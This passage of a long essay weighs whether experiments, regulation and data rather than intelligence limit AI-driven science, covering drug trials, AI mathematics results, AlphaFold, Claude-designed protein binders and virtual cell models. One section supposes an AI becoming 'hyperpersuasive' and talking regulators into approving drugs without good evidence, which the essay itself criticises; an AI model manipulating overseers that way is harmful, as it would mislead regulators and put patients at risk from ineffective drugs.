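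Biologists can kill and measure a new batch of cells at each stage and combine the results, but the average may not match what any cell did. Suppose half the cells in a dish switch a gene fully on after one hour, and the rest after three. At two hours the gene's average activity is half its maximum, even though the gene is either fully on or off in every cell.

Plesa's example of a better instrument is the voltage clamp. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used one to work out how nerves produce electrical signals, and published their equations in 1952. The clamp measured the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and continuously supplied the current needed to hold it steady. That current showed how the channels in the membrane were opening and closing. The equations still predict nerve impulses, but they cover only one of the thousands of variables that Plesa wants to measure and control. Hodgkin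 and Huxley were also lucky that squid have a nerve fibre wide enough to take a wire.

Plesa says he goes further than Amodei, who thinks experiments are slow. Plesa thinks the most important ones are impossible at any budget because nobody has the instruments. That may be true today, but a budget can also pay for inventing instruments, and Amodei expects AI to be especially good at inventing research tools. If Amodei is right, the missing instruments are more a good early project for a very capable AI than a lasting limit on it. According to the Wyss Institute's *Alex Plesa*, Plesa is also preparing a start-up to develop cell and gene therapies, which would benefit from better instruments.

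### Trials, rules and factories

Ruxandra Teslo thinks medicine would still advance slowly even if we understood the biology much better. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) uses scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and asks whether it has produced more drugs for the money. Eroom's law suggests that it hasn't. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips got better and cheaper while drugs got more expensive to develop. Scannell and his colleagues, who named the law in 2012, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it had fallen about eightyfold, although biologists had learned over the same period to read genomes and to test thousands of compounds with robots.

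The law is good evidence that better science is not enough on its own, but it doesn't show that regulation is the main problem. New drugs have to compete with good old ones, which get cheaper when their patents expire. Koller, in an interview with McKinsey, instead blamed wrong decisions about which drugs to pursue, since each success has to pay for all the failures. The decline has eased in the past decade. Teslo attributes this partly to genetics, which helps companies choose targets, and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence. The recent improvement therefore supports both Koller's explanation and the regulatory one.

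The case of an infant known as KJ is better evidence for Teslo. He was born in 2024 with a single-letter error in a gene that helps the liver clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment for that error and gave him the first dose about six months after his diagnosis. He improved enough to go home. Teslo writes that the scientists have everything they need scientifically but can't easily do the same for the next child because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulatory requirements.

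The delay here comes from rules and factories, which people can change, rather than from waiting for a discovery or for a slow disease to run its course. In November 2025 the leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a way to approve such treatments based on evidence from a few patients. But KJ's disease was unusually well suited to this approach, because doctors knew exactly which DNA letter to correct and could see quickly whether his ammonia levels improved. For most cases of Alzheimer's, doctors don't know of an equivalent error to correct and have no quick way to tell whether a treatment is working.

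Teslo also cites China, where biotech companies now account for more than half of the deals in which big Western drug companies license new medicines, up from none a decade ago. She attributes much of this rise to faster trials. Since 2018, Chinese companies have been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. China also had more investment and many scientists returning from abroad, so the effect of regulation can't be cleanly separated from these other factors. But its rise shows that a country can change its position in the industry in less time than it takes to develop a typical drug.

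Money doesn't necessarily go where the delay is. Teslo credits Adaptimmune with two transformative therapies for rare cancers, but says the company is struggling to survive because of the cost of developing them. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs, the AI drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026. The biotech investor Bruce Booth expects a "drug abundance" that will make the industry less productive in the near term. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the result to fast cars queuing at a single toll booth, which represents Phase 2, when companies usually first test whether a drug works in patients.

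Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in life-science start-ups, is more optimistic. It thinks AI could lower the roughly $2 billion cost of a successful drug by raising success rates and shortening approval times, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI cutting costs of drug development* (2026). This is consistent with Booth's view if the AI gets better at rejecting bad candidates as well as producing new ones.

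Teslo also has an interest in her conclusion, since she works on trial policy and sells subscriptions to her newsletter. But she isn't defending the drug industry's current methods, and her examples are reasonably convincing without relying on her authority.

### A forecast from inside both industries

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, gave a more modest forecast in November 2026. He told the *Financial Times* that people understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body but a much larger share of language and computer code, which makes those easier for AI to learn. Nobody can really measure such a percentage, so it is best read as an expression of humility. קאהאן (2026) reports his more useful estimates in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. He estimates that AI already cuts up to two years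 from the four that early drug discovery usually takes. Within a decade, he expects it to reduce average development time from 12 years to eight, and he hopes it will raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 percent.

If companies started the same number of trials as now, this would give patients 50% more new drugs each year, and each drug would arrive four years sooner. That would be a huge benefit, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

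Narasimhan also sits on the board of Anthropic, so he was contradicting the chief executive of a company he helps to oversee. He has interests on both sides. Novartis lists him as a director of the US drug industry's lobbying group, and an industry leader benefits if people believe that drug companies' experience is hard to replace, whereas Anthropic benefits if they believe the opposite. Anthropic had reportedly paid $400 million for the drug-discovery start-up Coefficient Bio shortly before he joined the board, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis CEO joins board of "responsible" AI firm Anthropic*.

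The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of the case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them happen at different speeds, and that the pace of human and institutional change limits adoption. Kelly makes much the same point with his comparison to electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also write books and a newsletter that criticise AI hype, so they have a reputational stake in this view. Their argument is mainly about how fast a finding changes the world, and it could be right even if AI made discoveries very quickly.

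### Whether AI would remove these limits too

A natural reply is that designing instruments, raising money and changing people's minds all take intelligence, so a capable enough AI would do those things too. Teslo heard a version of this at a dinner with someone from an AI company. She had argued that trials and regulation would hold medicine back, and compared the problem to housing. People have known how to build better homes for decades, she argued, but homes cost more than ever because the political will is lacking. The AI employee answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on some tests.

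Teslo recounts a sleepless night after this conversation, but she still held that a lack of intelligence is often not what stops the world from changing. This restates her position more than it answers his. The housing example does offer an answer, because homeowners who oppose new building often have something to lose from it, and a better argument doesn't change that. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

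Medicine is a more hopeful case than housing, because almost everyone wants cures. But regulators should base their decisions on evidence. If an AI talked them into approving drugs without good evidence, approvals would be faster, but some of those drugs wouldn't work. A more legitimate route is to convince regulators that researchers can reliably predict how a drug will behave in people. According to a Chinese report of the interview, Narasimhan thinks regulators might then relax their requirements, though he still expects animal and human tests to be unavoidable for now.

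An AI could earn that trust by publishing its predictions before trials finish. To be 95 percent confident that it is wrong less than one time in twenty, regulators would need to see it get 59 out of 59 predictions right. Companies already run far more than 59 trials at once, so this record might take only one round of trials to build. The record would then save time on later drugs that resembled those in it. For a drug that worked in an entirely new way, it would be much weaker evidence, and regulators would have good reason to ask for a full trial.

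The case for AI getting past the other limits is stronger. Companies that pitch themselves on AI already find it easy to raise money, and engineers can test many instruments much faster than doctors can test drugs. But even if AI eventually overcomes every obstacle people have created, patients would benefit from removing some of them sooner. Cheaper manufacturing would help the next child like KJ now. Removing obstacles early would also leave a future AI with fewer factories to build and fewer regulators to convince.

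## What AI did in mathematics and in laboratory science in 2026

Mathematicians don't need factories, patients or regulators. If slow experiments and institutions hold back the other sciences, AI should make its fastest progress in mathematics. In 2026 it did, and it made much less progress in laboratory science.

### Points in a plane

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one unit between neighbours has about 2*n* such pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On the original grid, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid to suit other distances gives even more pairs, but the number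 per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could exceed that limit.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, *n* points can be arranged in the plane so that at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model treated the square grid from Erdős's own construction as a simple number system and replaced it with much richer ones from algebraic number theory, in which far more numbers lie exactly one unit from zero. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

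No experiment could have settled the question. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, a few pages long, in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that small, *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before *n*<sup>δ</sup> reached 2, so drawing points, by hand or by computer, would never reveal the difference.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explained in the same paper why people had missed the answer. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with an unpromising generalisation of the grid, and know the right parts of number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, noted that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people could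 learn much more from what they already have, though here they had theorems rather than measurements.

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected.

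### From a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis

The next famous result was another counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that every map whose formulas are polynomials, and whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches a small region. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

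On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable. The counterexample is a map that sends two different inputs to the same output, so checking it takes little more than working out the determinant and substituting the two points. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it the same day with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

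Longer proofs take longer to check, but the time is still short by the standards of medicine. By June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) had described a system that translated the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of code for another proof checker, Lean. The translation assumed two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers compared the statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

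Gowers won his bet in less than five months. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a huge class of problems that computer scientists think no fast program can solve. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. These two results are hard to describe as lucky searches for a counterexample.

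The First Proof challenge of February 2026 is a better guide to how often AI fails than its famous successes are. It consisted of ten research problems that mathematicians had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's system Aletheia solved six of them in the week allowed, the best result. Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in medicine, because a proof checker can quickly reject a bad proof, while a drug company may spend years on a bad drug.

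### Calculations about codes and physics

AI has had similar success with calculations outside pure mathematics. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. A signature scheme is a fully written-down set of mathematical rules, so an attacker can learn everything about it by reading.

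The physics result is closer to Kelly's subject. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

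If "knowing" includes working out what a theory implies, these results show that Kelly was wrong to think even brilliant physicists would know nothing new without a collider. But each of the 50 problems was to work out a consequence of a physical theory that was assumed to be true. Finding out whether the theory is true still takes an experiment, as it did with the Higgs particle.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

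The best broad evidence about the rest of science comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveyed more than 600 scientists about how AI had changed their work, analysed about 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini, and compiled a list of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. The surveyed scientists who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research.

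Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives figures from a survey of 637 scientists. Of those surveyed, 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

These numbers fit the idea of an experiment bottleneck, in which ideas are plentiful and progress waits on testing them, but they support Kelly less than they seem to. Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, and reported in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter of the scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Even if the bottleneck had recently moved for everyone in that quarter,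 it must have moved to something else for the other 20 percent or so of scientists whose bottleneck had moved.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test 15, and with AI it thinks of 60 and tests 20. Its backlog now grows by 40 a year instead of 5, although it runs a third more tests. The extra hypotheses might also be better or worse than the old ones. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not looked at their quality.

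Checking AI's work takes up some of the time AI saves. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. How long checking takes depends on the field. A programmer can run the code, but a biologist checking an AI's prediction about a protein may have to do the experiment itself, by making the protein and testing it in living cells.

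The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent users of AI. Most of the study's leaders also work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists, though a finding that AI leaves the slowest part of research untouched does little to promote those products. A bigger limitation is that the survey relied on scientists' descriptions of their own working lives and did not measure whether they discovered more.

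A study by OpenAI has the same gap. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and their optimism isn't surprising, since they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

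### Two days and most of a decade

In *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind wrote that AI agents make ideas easy to produce while testing stays slow and expensive, with mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions. Its most striking example comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade studying how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google, without giving it the team's unpublished answer. Two days later it returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched the team's own, that the bacteria's mobile DNA takes tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species.

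New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist a paper that Penadés's group published in 2023. The paper showed that these pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but take tails from viruses in order to spread. Co-Scientist still had to work out that the DNA could use tails from many different viruses, and so enter many different species. That was a real step, and the team had taken a long time to reach it. But in the comparison of two days with a decade, the AI started near the end of the work, with a paper that depended on the team's earlier experiments, while the people started at the beginning.

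The experiments also showed which of the five explanations was right. Even so, testing the AI's first choice first would have saved a laboratory a lot of time, and Google DeepMind thinks the hint would have saved Penadés's team years. This is the kind of saving Anissimov meant when he argued that a better mind would need fewer experiments.

In Google DeepMind's second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University and Co-Scientist each chose existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's helped. If the five drugs had been divided at random, both effective ones would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The tests also don't show whether the drugs work in patients.

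### Why biology is behind

Kelly's claim was about problems that need data from the physical world, and 2026 went roughly as he would have predicted. AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while many scientists in other fields reported longer queues of untested ideas.

Models may also be worse at biology than at mathematics because they have had less practice at it, not because thought is less useful there. AI companies have concentrated on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. They train models partly by rewarding correct solutions, which requires huge numbers of problems that can be checked quickly and reliably. OpenAI said that mathematics was a clear test of reasoning because its problems are precise and people can check the proofs.

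This explanation is probably partly right, but it is closer to Kelly's argument than it seems. Biology offers so few problems whose answers can be checked instantly because finding the right answer often takes an experiment. If a model has to practise on real results, slow experiments delay its training as well as its discoveries.

One year is also too short for a fair comparison. If an AI had proposed the right treatment for Alzheimer's in May 2026, on the day OpenAI announced its disproof, nobody could have known by December that it was right. Amodei and Kelly would both expect very few AI-designed cures so soon. They disagree about how many will arrive after the first round of tests, and the results of 2026 can't settle that.

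*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can help even where physical experiments limit the pace of research. AI can compare a new hypothesis with far more old results than any person could read, generate many rival models and propose the experiments that would best distinguish them. If this is right, laboratories should get more discoveries from the same number of tests. One reason for doubt is that about half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI was encouraging them to choose safer projects. A laboratory that tests only ideas that are almost certainly true can succeed more often, but it will learn less from each test.

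Researchers could test whether intelligence is making up for some of the shortage of experiments by tracking a large sample of hypotheses, some from people and some from AI. They would record how long it takes before each hypothesis is tested, whether it passes and how surprising the result is. If AI's hypotheses pass more often without becoming less surprising, intelligence is making up for some of the shortage. Laboratories could also reduce the shortage directly by automating tests. Google DeepMind is investing in this, although it concedes that "even automation cannot rush nature's clock".

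## How far existing data go: AlphaFold and models of the cell

Laboratories can skip a test if someone can predict its result from earlier tests. The best example in biology is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It bears directly on the 2008 dispute, because the Singularity Institute's imagined AI solved protein folding in a few hours and then sent its emails.

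### The folding problem

In the early 1960s the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unravelled an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded by itself. This suggested that, for many proteins, the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape. But there are too many possible shapes to try them all. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3⁹⁹ possible shapes, or more than 10⁴⁷.

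The obvious alternative was to calculate the forces between the atoms and follow the chain as it folds. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that these calculations were too large for even moderate-sized proteins and that the physical models were not accurate enough. Around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers began turning to statistics instead. Knowing the laws of physics had not been enough, though a much better mind might have found shortcuts that people missed.

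Biologists measured the shapes of proteins one at a time. They grew crystals of a protein and fired X-rays at them, or froze the protein and imaged it with an electron microscope. A single structure could take months or years and cost, by the usual estimate, about $100,000.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences of related proteins, such as versions of the same protein in other species. One of these databases holds about 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the sequences it finds so that each column shows the same position in the protein chain.

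It then looks for positions that change together. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that made both positive would push them apart, and organisms with that mutation would tend to die out unless a second mutation restored the attraction. Among 100 related sequences, a biologist might find 50 with a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at 80, and 50 with the reverse. If the two positions varied independently, about half the sequences would have matching charges. Finding none is good evidence that the positions touch, although they are 68 links apart along the chain.

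Such clues can mislead, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. AlphaFold 2 considers all the pairs at once, which helps. It keeps a table of every pair of amino acids (73,536 pairs for a chain of 384) and adjusts the entries three at a time to make them consistent. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The program revises the table and its analysis of the related sequences together, through 48 layers of the network.

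Next, AlphaFold builds the shape by treating the amino acids as loose pieces that all start at the same point, then moving and turning each one to fit the table. It lets the chain come apart during this stage, which makes it easier to rearrange. It then feeds the result back through the whole network and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues examined the intermediate shapes and found that the program settled on a shape for some proteins almost at once, but kept rearranging one protein from the Covid-19 virus through nearly the full depth of the network.

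Finally, the program estimates its own accuracy by scoring each amino acid from 0 to 100 on how closely its predicted position is likely to match experimental results. Across 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76, so biologists have a fair idea of which predictions to trust.

The network trained for about eleven days on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and learned to turn patterns of mutation into distances without being given the rules. The researchers then used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the measured structures together. The new network was considerably more accurate, which supports Yudkowsky's view because the improvement came from existing data without any new experiments.

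### The blind test

Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested protein structure prediction methods every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes the procedure. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Teams have three weeks to return their predictions. The organisers choose proteins that are harder to predict, on average, than a random selection from the archive.

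At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each chain. That is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

CASP's main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. For example, a prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent within those distances scores about 84. Largely random predictions score around 20, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that in the overall ranking, which is on a different scale, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1.

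The program also did well outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that biologists had released after its training data ended and that had no close relatives in those data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. For some proteins, the prediction may even have been more accurate than the experimental structure. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares the predicted and experimental structures of three CASP14 proteins with the raw laboratory measurements. For two of them, the prediction fitted the measurements at least as well as the experimental structure did.

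### Fifty years of other people's experiments

By July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Measuring that many at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, though biologists would never have measured most of them. Only about a third of the predictions had the highest level of confidence, but a biologist who needs a protein's shape can now often get a good prediction in minutes instead of waiting months. The Singularity Institute was right that computers would be able to predict how proteins fold, and the AI it imagined would not have needed new measurements to predict the shapes of most natural proteins.

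As Kelly's supporters can point out, AlphaFold 2 could do without new experiments because biologists had already done so many. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied the structures used to train it, opened in 1971 with seven structures. By April 2018, the cutoff for AlphaFold 2's training data, the bank held about 140,000. By the usual estimate, those structures represent $14 billion of laboratory work over 47 years.

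AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all the structures it was trained on, though. OpenFold, a public reconstruction of it, was nearly as accurate when trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, as when trained on all of them. The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures around 1999. With modern computers and sequence databases, a much better learner might therefore have solved the problem almost two decades earlier.

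The databases matter because Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and biologists collected most of those billions of sequences after 1999. Greater intelligence could probably have shortened the wait by years, but prediction would still have required thousands of measured structures and a large collection of sequences. This fits the weaker version of Kelly's premise better than the strong one, since the data were insufficient at some earlier date but became sufficient long before anyone knew how to use them.

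### What a predicted shape leaves out

AlphaFold 2 predicts a single fixed shape for a protein, but many proteins have to move to do their work. The third protein in the comparison with laboratory measurements moves a lot, and the experimenters' structure fitted the data for it better than the prediction did. The program also doesn't show how a chain folds, which is what Vijay Pande's volunteers were simulating.

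Mutations are another weakness. Changing one amino acid hardly affects the comparison with related sequences, so AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape for a mutant protein, even when the real one would be unstable. *MoDAFold* adds a simulation of how the atoms move, which is meant to correct this. Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. A protein's shape alone also can't show whether a drug that fits it will help a patient, so trials in people are still needed.

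Later programs have dealt with some of these problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA and drug-like molecules. In May 2026 the research nonprofit Biohub (2026) announced a family of open models, including ESMFold2. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub used the models to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures and to design proteins that attached to five disease targets in laboratory tests.

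Predicting whether two proteins will stick together is still much harder than predicting the shape of one. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared several programs on 3,532 designed proteins, 391 of which had stuck to their targets in laboratory tests. A program that ranked every successful design above every failure would score 1. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, ESMFold2 0.61, and a combination of three newer models 0.66.

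### Proteins designed by Claude

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, made this comparison while preparing a larger experiment to test whether Claude could design new proteins, called binders, that attach to chosen target proteins. Many medicines work this way. Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, the names of 16 targets, a cloud computing budget and a guide of about 16,000 words on how to run such a project. The models chose which part of each target to aim at, installed public design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. They worked for 24 hours on a single target and 48 hours on 14 at once.

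Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets. The laboratories did not know which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27 percent) attached, including at least one for each of 14 targets. Claude's first choices attached 49 percent of the time. Anthropic used its own rule to combine the two laboratories' results, but the rule made little difference, since Adaptyv alone had counted 336 successes.

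Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 percent as the typical success rate. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs attached, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because its reading list included the competition's results. Anthropic also didn't ask human experts to do the same task with the same budget. Still, the broader trend strongly supports Anissimov's argument that better choices reduce the number of experiments. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects of this kind tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a binder, while recent methods need tens or hundreds.

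The effect on total time is smaller. Anthropic says that running the design programs usually takes an expert days and often weeks, and Adaptyv estimates a couple of weeks for the laboratory tests. If design time falls from two weeks to one day and testing still takes two weeks, a round of design and testing falls from 28 days to 15. Even if Claude designed proteins instantly, the round would take 14 days because of the tests.

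The experiment resembles the institute's scenario of the email and the courier. An AI designed new proteins, and outside laboratories made them. This took weeks instead of days, but the failure rate is a bigger problem for the scenario. If a device needed five new proteins and each had a 27 percent chance of working, all five would work about one time in 700. Using only first choices, each with a 49 percent chance of working, would improve the odds to about one in 35. The AI could instead order 30 versions of each protein, but then someone would have to test them to find out which ones worked.

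Claude's own predictions could not replace that step. None of its 90 designs for one bacterial protein attached, while 54 of 90 designs for another target did, although the prediction programs had given both sets nearly the same scores. Attaching is also only the first requirement for a medicine. The laboratories did not test whether the proteins had any useful effect, and nobody measured their shapes.

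Newer models have done better. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, across 12 targets, nearly half of Claude Mythos 5.1's designs attached. The set of targets was smaller, so the two success rates are not strictly comparable. But if the rate keeps rising, AI may soon need only a handful of designs to find a binder for a typical target.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Drug developers also want to know how a whole cell will respond when a protein or gene changes. Biologists study this by turning one gene up or down and measuring the activity of thousands of others. Several research groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to try to predict these responses without the experiment, but their results so far are much weaker than AlphaFold's.

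*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared seven such models with deliberately simple methods. One test used data from a cancer cell line in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half.

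The simple method added up the effects of the single genes, measured on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of gene X, and turning up gene B quadruples it, then the method predicts that turning up both will multiply X's activity by eight. Every neural network had substantially larger errors than this method. Adding works well on average because gene pairs rarely have surprising effects. Of about 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 clearly departed from the sum. But biologists care most about the surprises, and the networks were no better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change.

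In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of disturbing single genes that had not been disturbed in their training data. None of the networks consistently did better than using the average response to other genes as the prediction. A simple statistical model did better when it was first trained on experiments on a different type of cell. Training on ordinary cell atlases, which record undisturbed cells, helped only slightly, even though the atlases contain far more data than the experiments. This is to be expected, because observing that two genes are active together can't show which one drives the other.

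Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but others have found much the same. *Systema*, also from August 2025, found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported similar results on a related task. But the 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent comparisons in which the large models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

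### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit, runs an annual contest that it hopes will do for cells what CASP did for proteins. In the first contest, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how human embryonic stem cells would respond when experimenters turned down particular genes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) reported that the models did not consistently beat naive methods, although they had improved at some tasks, such as telling the effects of different genes apart. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because its AI methods alone were not reliably better.

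The second contest was harder and closer to what drug developers need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams saw only undisturbed cells from each new cell line and had to predict how those cells would change when experimenters reduced the activity of listed genes. Teams could use any other data. The final test covered 300 genes in three cell lines.

According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the leading teams looked up what had happened when experimenters turned down the same gene in other kinds of cell, then adjusted the result for the new cell. They could do this because nearly all of the 300 genes already appeared in public experiments. Even Xaira Therapeutics, which had trained a large model on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's predictions with experimental results and came third.

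The adjustments were too small. When experimenters turned down one gene in different cell lines, the responses had an average similarity of 0.55, on a scale where identical responses score 1. The ten best models in the preliminary round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how they differ. They also predicted too many effects. In the preliminary round, turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but the winning model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said the models did not yet add much to simply using the measurements from another cell line.

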